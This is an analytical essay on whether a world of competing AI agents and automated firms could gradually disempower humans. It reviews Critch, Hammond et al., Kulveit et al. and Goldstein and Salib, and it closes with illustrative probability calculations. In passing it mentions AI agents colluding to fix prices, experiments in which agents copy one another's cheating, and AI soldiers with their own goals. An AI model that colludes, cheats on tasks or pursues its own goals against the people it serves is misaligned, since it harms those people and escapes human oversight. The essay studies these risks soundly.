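Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, worries about competition itself. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several versions of one story. Firms adopt software that helps manage their staff. Those that automate more of their decisions close deals faster, so others follow. The automated firms trade more and more with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, but boards and regulators can no longer tell what the firms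 are doing. Eventually the firms use up the farmland, water and air that people need. All the versions end this way, though in one engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate too.

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that continues no matter which participants carry out each step. In a harmless example, a group walking to a restaurant keeps going when one person wanders off, and she catches up. Similarly, shutting down one company would leave the competitive pressure on all the others in place. Critch therefore wants to reduce that pressure and build more cooperative ways of interacting, as well as make each AI system safe. He also says that some of these processes are good, and he supports having companies compete to supply regulation.

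How quickly competition displaces people depends on how much a firm gains by doing without them. Suppose careful firms and fully automated ones each start with half the economy. If the careful firms grow by 9% a year and the automated ones by 10%, the careful firms still have 39% after 50 years. If the careful firms grow by 50% a year and the automated ones by 100%, the careful firms have only 5% after ten years. A modest tax could cancel the automated firms' advantage in the first case, but legislators would have very little time to act in the second.

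Companies also have owners, which makes the ending of Critch's story puzzling. An AI manager that served its shareholders well would warn them before the water ran out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a similar objection to the wider argument that all humans could lose control. A fairly small number of people run the leading countries and AI companies. If AI systems do what these people want, it is unclear why these people would compete so hard that they lost power.

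Critch's story is still plausible despite this objection if owners give up their checks one at a time to keep up with rivals, just as competition could lead companies to drop human supervision. But a threat of extinction would give powerful people a much better reason to cooperate than most shared problems do. The post on gradual disempowerment accepts that there is a real risk of a milder outcome, in which AI concentrates power among a small group of business executives, officials and owners of capital. Such a world would not be benign if everyone else lost more than they gained.

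*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three kinds of failure among the agents themselves. In miscoordination, agents with compatible aims get in one another's way. In conflict, agents with different aims fail to reach a compromise that would suit them both. In collusion, agents cooperate at someone else's expense. Remedies for one can worsen another. Agents that can make binding promises are less likely to fight, but sellers' agents could use the same ability to fix prices.

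Hammond and colleagues also identify seven risk factors, including selection pressures, network effects and problems of commitment and trust. Their report is more useful for finding risks than for estimating them, because it lists ways to fail without showing how often failure happens. Several of the factors also restate background conditions, so someone who has already lowered her estimate of a good outcome because agents have weak reputations shouldn't lower it again because trust is on the list.

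### Did markets serve people because they needed them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a different explanation of why markets and states have served people. People could vote and choose what to buy, but firms also needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures needed people to pass them on. If AI systems do these jobs better, people can lose influence gradually, without any AI seizing power. The losses can also reinforce one another, for instance if firms that no longer employ anyone use their wealth to change the law.

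The two sides differ most on this point. If decentralized order is benign only when people are needed, the optimistic argument left out a condition that AI agents remove by being good at their work. Making the agents honest, varied and loosely connected would not restore it.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, called liberal democracy an "aberration" in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying it emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. Some history fits this explanation. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men under 21 to fight in Vietnam. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers, so other forces, including moral argument, must matter too.

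Being needed is also not enough to protect people. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population around 1350 and made labour scarce. Wages rose in England, but over the following centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe tied peasants to the land. The economist Evsey Domar explained in 1970 that scarce labour can have this effect when land is plentiful, because workers can leave to farm for themselves and landowners gain a lot by forcing them to stay. A reader of the essay *The Technology of Liberalism* commented that a slave in a diamond mine can be very productive and still have no freedom. The commenter instead credits the spread of military power, arguing that democracy became easier once a peasant with a gun could kill a knight.

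These cases suggest that people were safest when others needed something from them and they could refuse to provide it. Miners could win a strike because the owner needed coal and couldn't easily force them to dig. This leverage is a better candidate for the missing condition than labour alone. AI could reduce it by replacing the miners, and also by guarding the mine, which would make the miners easier to coerce.

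People can also live well without being needed. Pensioners in rich democracies do, but they vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Qatar's citizens live well on gas revenue that depends little on their own work, but they have little say over their government, and the foreigners who do most of the country's work have much less. So losing leverage doesn't have to make people poor, but it makes their comfort depend more on the goodwill of whoever has power.

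*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI develops within a wider society, so if it erodes economic and political systems, those systems might collapse and halt its progress before people lose all influence. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but such a collapse would not be benign either.

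### Ownership, wages and votes

Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. If automation is slow enough, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever. If people can only do tasks up to a certain level of complexity and machines reach that level, wages collapse.

Goldstein and Salib reply that too little is known to predict a collapse. If people remain better at some tasks, those tasks could become a larger part of the economy, as haircuts and teaching did when factories made goods cheap. Some buyers may also prefer a human nurse or musician. They accept that wages could fall far if AIs and people need the same scarce inputs, such as energy.

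If AI made a country much richer, replacing even a total loss of wages would be cheap. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which 60 is wages, and AI raises the total to 1,000 while wages fall to zero. Replacing the lost wages would take 6% of the new income. The harder problem is whether anything would force the people who control that income to pay.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that taxes on AI would preserve people's influence, even if the taxes prevented starvation. Markets would increasingly respond to AI systems, and a state funded by AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution gives ordinary people money to spend, so they would remain the main customers. For them to account for most spending, however, the state would have to transfer more than half of all income to them. If it transferred 6%, they would live as well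 as before, but their spending would direct only a small part of production. The owners' purchases would also count as human demand, but they would reflect the wants of far fewer people.

On representation, Goldstein and Salib argue that the comparison with oil states fails. In the economist Hazem Beblawi's account, the governments of such "rentier states" live on money from abroad and need few citizens to earn it. A government that taxed privately owned AI, they say, would depend on the AI's owners, who could threaten to stop production much as workers can strike. They add that if one private company owned all the AI, voters could easily seize its wealth or regulate it heavily.

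These replies are hard to combine. If a government can easily take over an AI company, it doesn't depend much on the owners' cooperation. Workers can withhold their labour, but someone who owns a few shares in a data centre can't move it or switch it off. The public would then have to rely almost entirely on democratic control. Norway, which Goldstein and Salib cite, is encouraging because its oil wealth has not made its government unresponsive. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969. If that order of events matters, voters should spread ownership of AI and protect their political rights while employers and governments still need them.

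One way votes could lose their force is through dilution. If each AI had one vote and creating an AI cost £10, anyone with £400 million could match the votes of 40 million humans. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that only follow their principals' orders, or capping the share of votes that AIs can cast. They also suggest putting such rules in a constitution.

The other is that rulers may stop needing to honour elections. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2006 that elites extended the vote partly because they feared revolution. The rich could break a promise to share wealth once the danger passed, so people had little reason to believe it, but the right to vote was harder to take back. If AI police made revolt hopeless, elites would have less reason to make or keep such a promise. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology may also give ordinary people dangerous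 weapons, and that AI soldiers might have their own goals and want redistribution. Neither reply is very reassuring, because cheap weapons would threaten everyone and poor AIs might demand money for AIs and none for people.

### Working out a prior

All the probabilities that follow are illustrations, chosen to show how the reasoning works. None is an estimate of how AI will turn out.

Leaving aside enforceable rules, which seem close to necessary, eight of the nine background conditions remain. If each has an independent 80% chance of holding and a benign order needs all eight, its chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The chance could be much higher if some conditions can make up for others.

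| Conditions that must hold | Chance of a benign order |
|---|---|
| All eight | 17% |
| At least seven | 50% |
| At least six | 80% |
| At least five | 94% |

Adding an 80% chance of enforceable rules would reduce the third figure from 80% to 64%. So even if optimists and pessimists agree about each condition separately, much of their disagreement could come from how far they think one condition can substitute for another.

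The conditions are also unlikely to be independent, because a capable regulator would improve several at once. Suppose good and bad regulation are equally likely, and each condition has a 95% chance of holding under good regulation and 65% under bad, so the average is still 80%. Compared with independent conditions, the chance that all eight hold rises from 17% to 35%, but the chance that at least six hold falls from 80% to 71%. Shared causes help if every condition is necessary, but they make backups less useful, because the backups tend to fail together.

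Instead of building a prior from conditions, someone could start from the record of human orders. Suppose she decides that it supports odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a benign outcome, which is 80%. She then sees evidence, such as experiments in which agents collude or copy one another's cheating, that she thinks is three times as likely if AI agents are heading for a harmful order. Bayes' rule divides her odds by three:

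4/1 × 1/3 = 4/3, or a probability of 4/7 ≈ 57%.

A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would lower this to 31%. But two experiments that test the same model in similar conditions are not independent, so the second should lower it by much less.

She also has to ask how often the same evidence would appear in a benign world, because researchers often design experiments to provoke failures. Suppose such an experiment would find cheating 90% of the time in a world heading for harm and 60% of the time in a benign one. The result is then only 1.5 times as likely in the harmful world, so even if it looks alarming, it should lower her 80% only to 73%.

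The dispute over leverage can change her estimate as much as the experiments do. Suppose she gives a benign outcome an 80% chance if markets would have served people even without depending on them, and 20% if they would not. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, her prior is 50%. The evidence that lowered 80% to 57% would lower 50% to 25%.

Researchers start with very different expectations. Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%. Goldstein and Salib call their view a "null hypothesis", meaning that today's liberal institutions may already hold most of the answers. Statisticians keep a null hypothesis until the evidence against it is strong enough, so it can survive a weak test without being probable. Goldstein and Salib's work gives a good reason to make critics explain exactly which argument for markets or democracy fails,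 but not a reason to start out 80% confident in their view.

A single prior also covers two different periods. While firms still need workers and governments still need voters, centuries of experience with markets are relevant, and 80% might be a reasonable starting probability of a good outcome. For an economy that runs without human labour, the precedents are a handful of oil and gas states, several of which were autocracies before they had oil and gas revenue. Someone could consistently start with a lower probability, such as 50%, for this second period.
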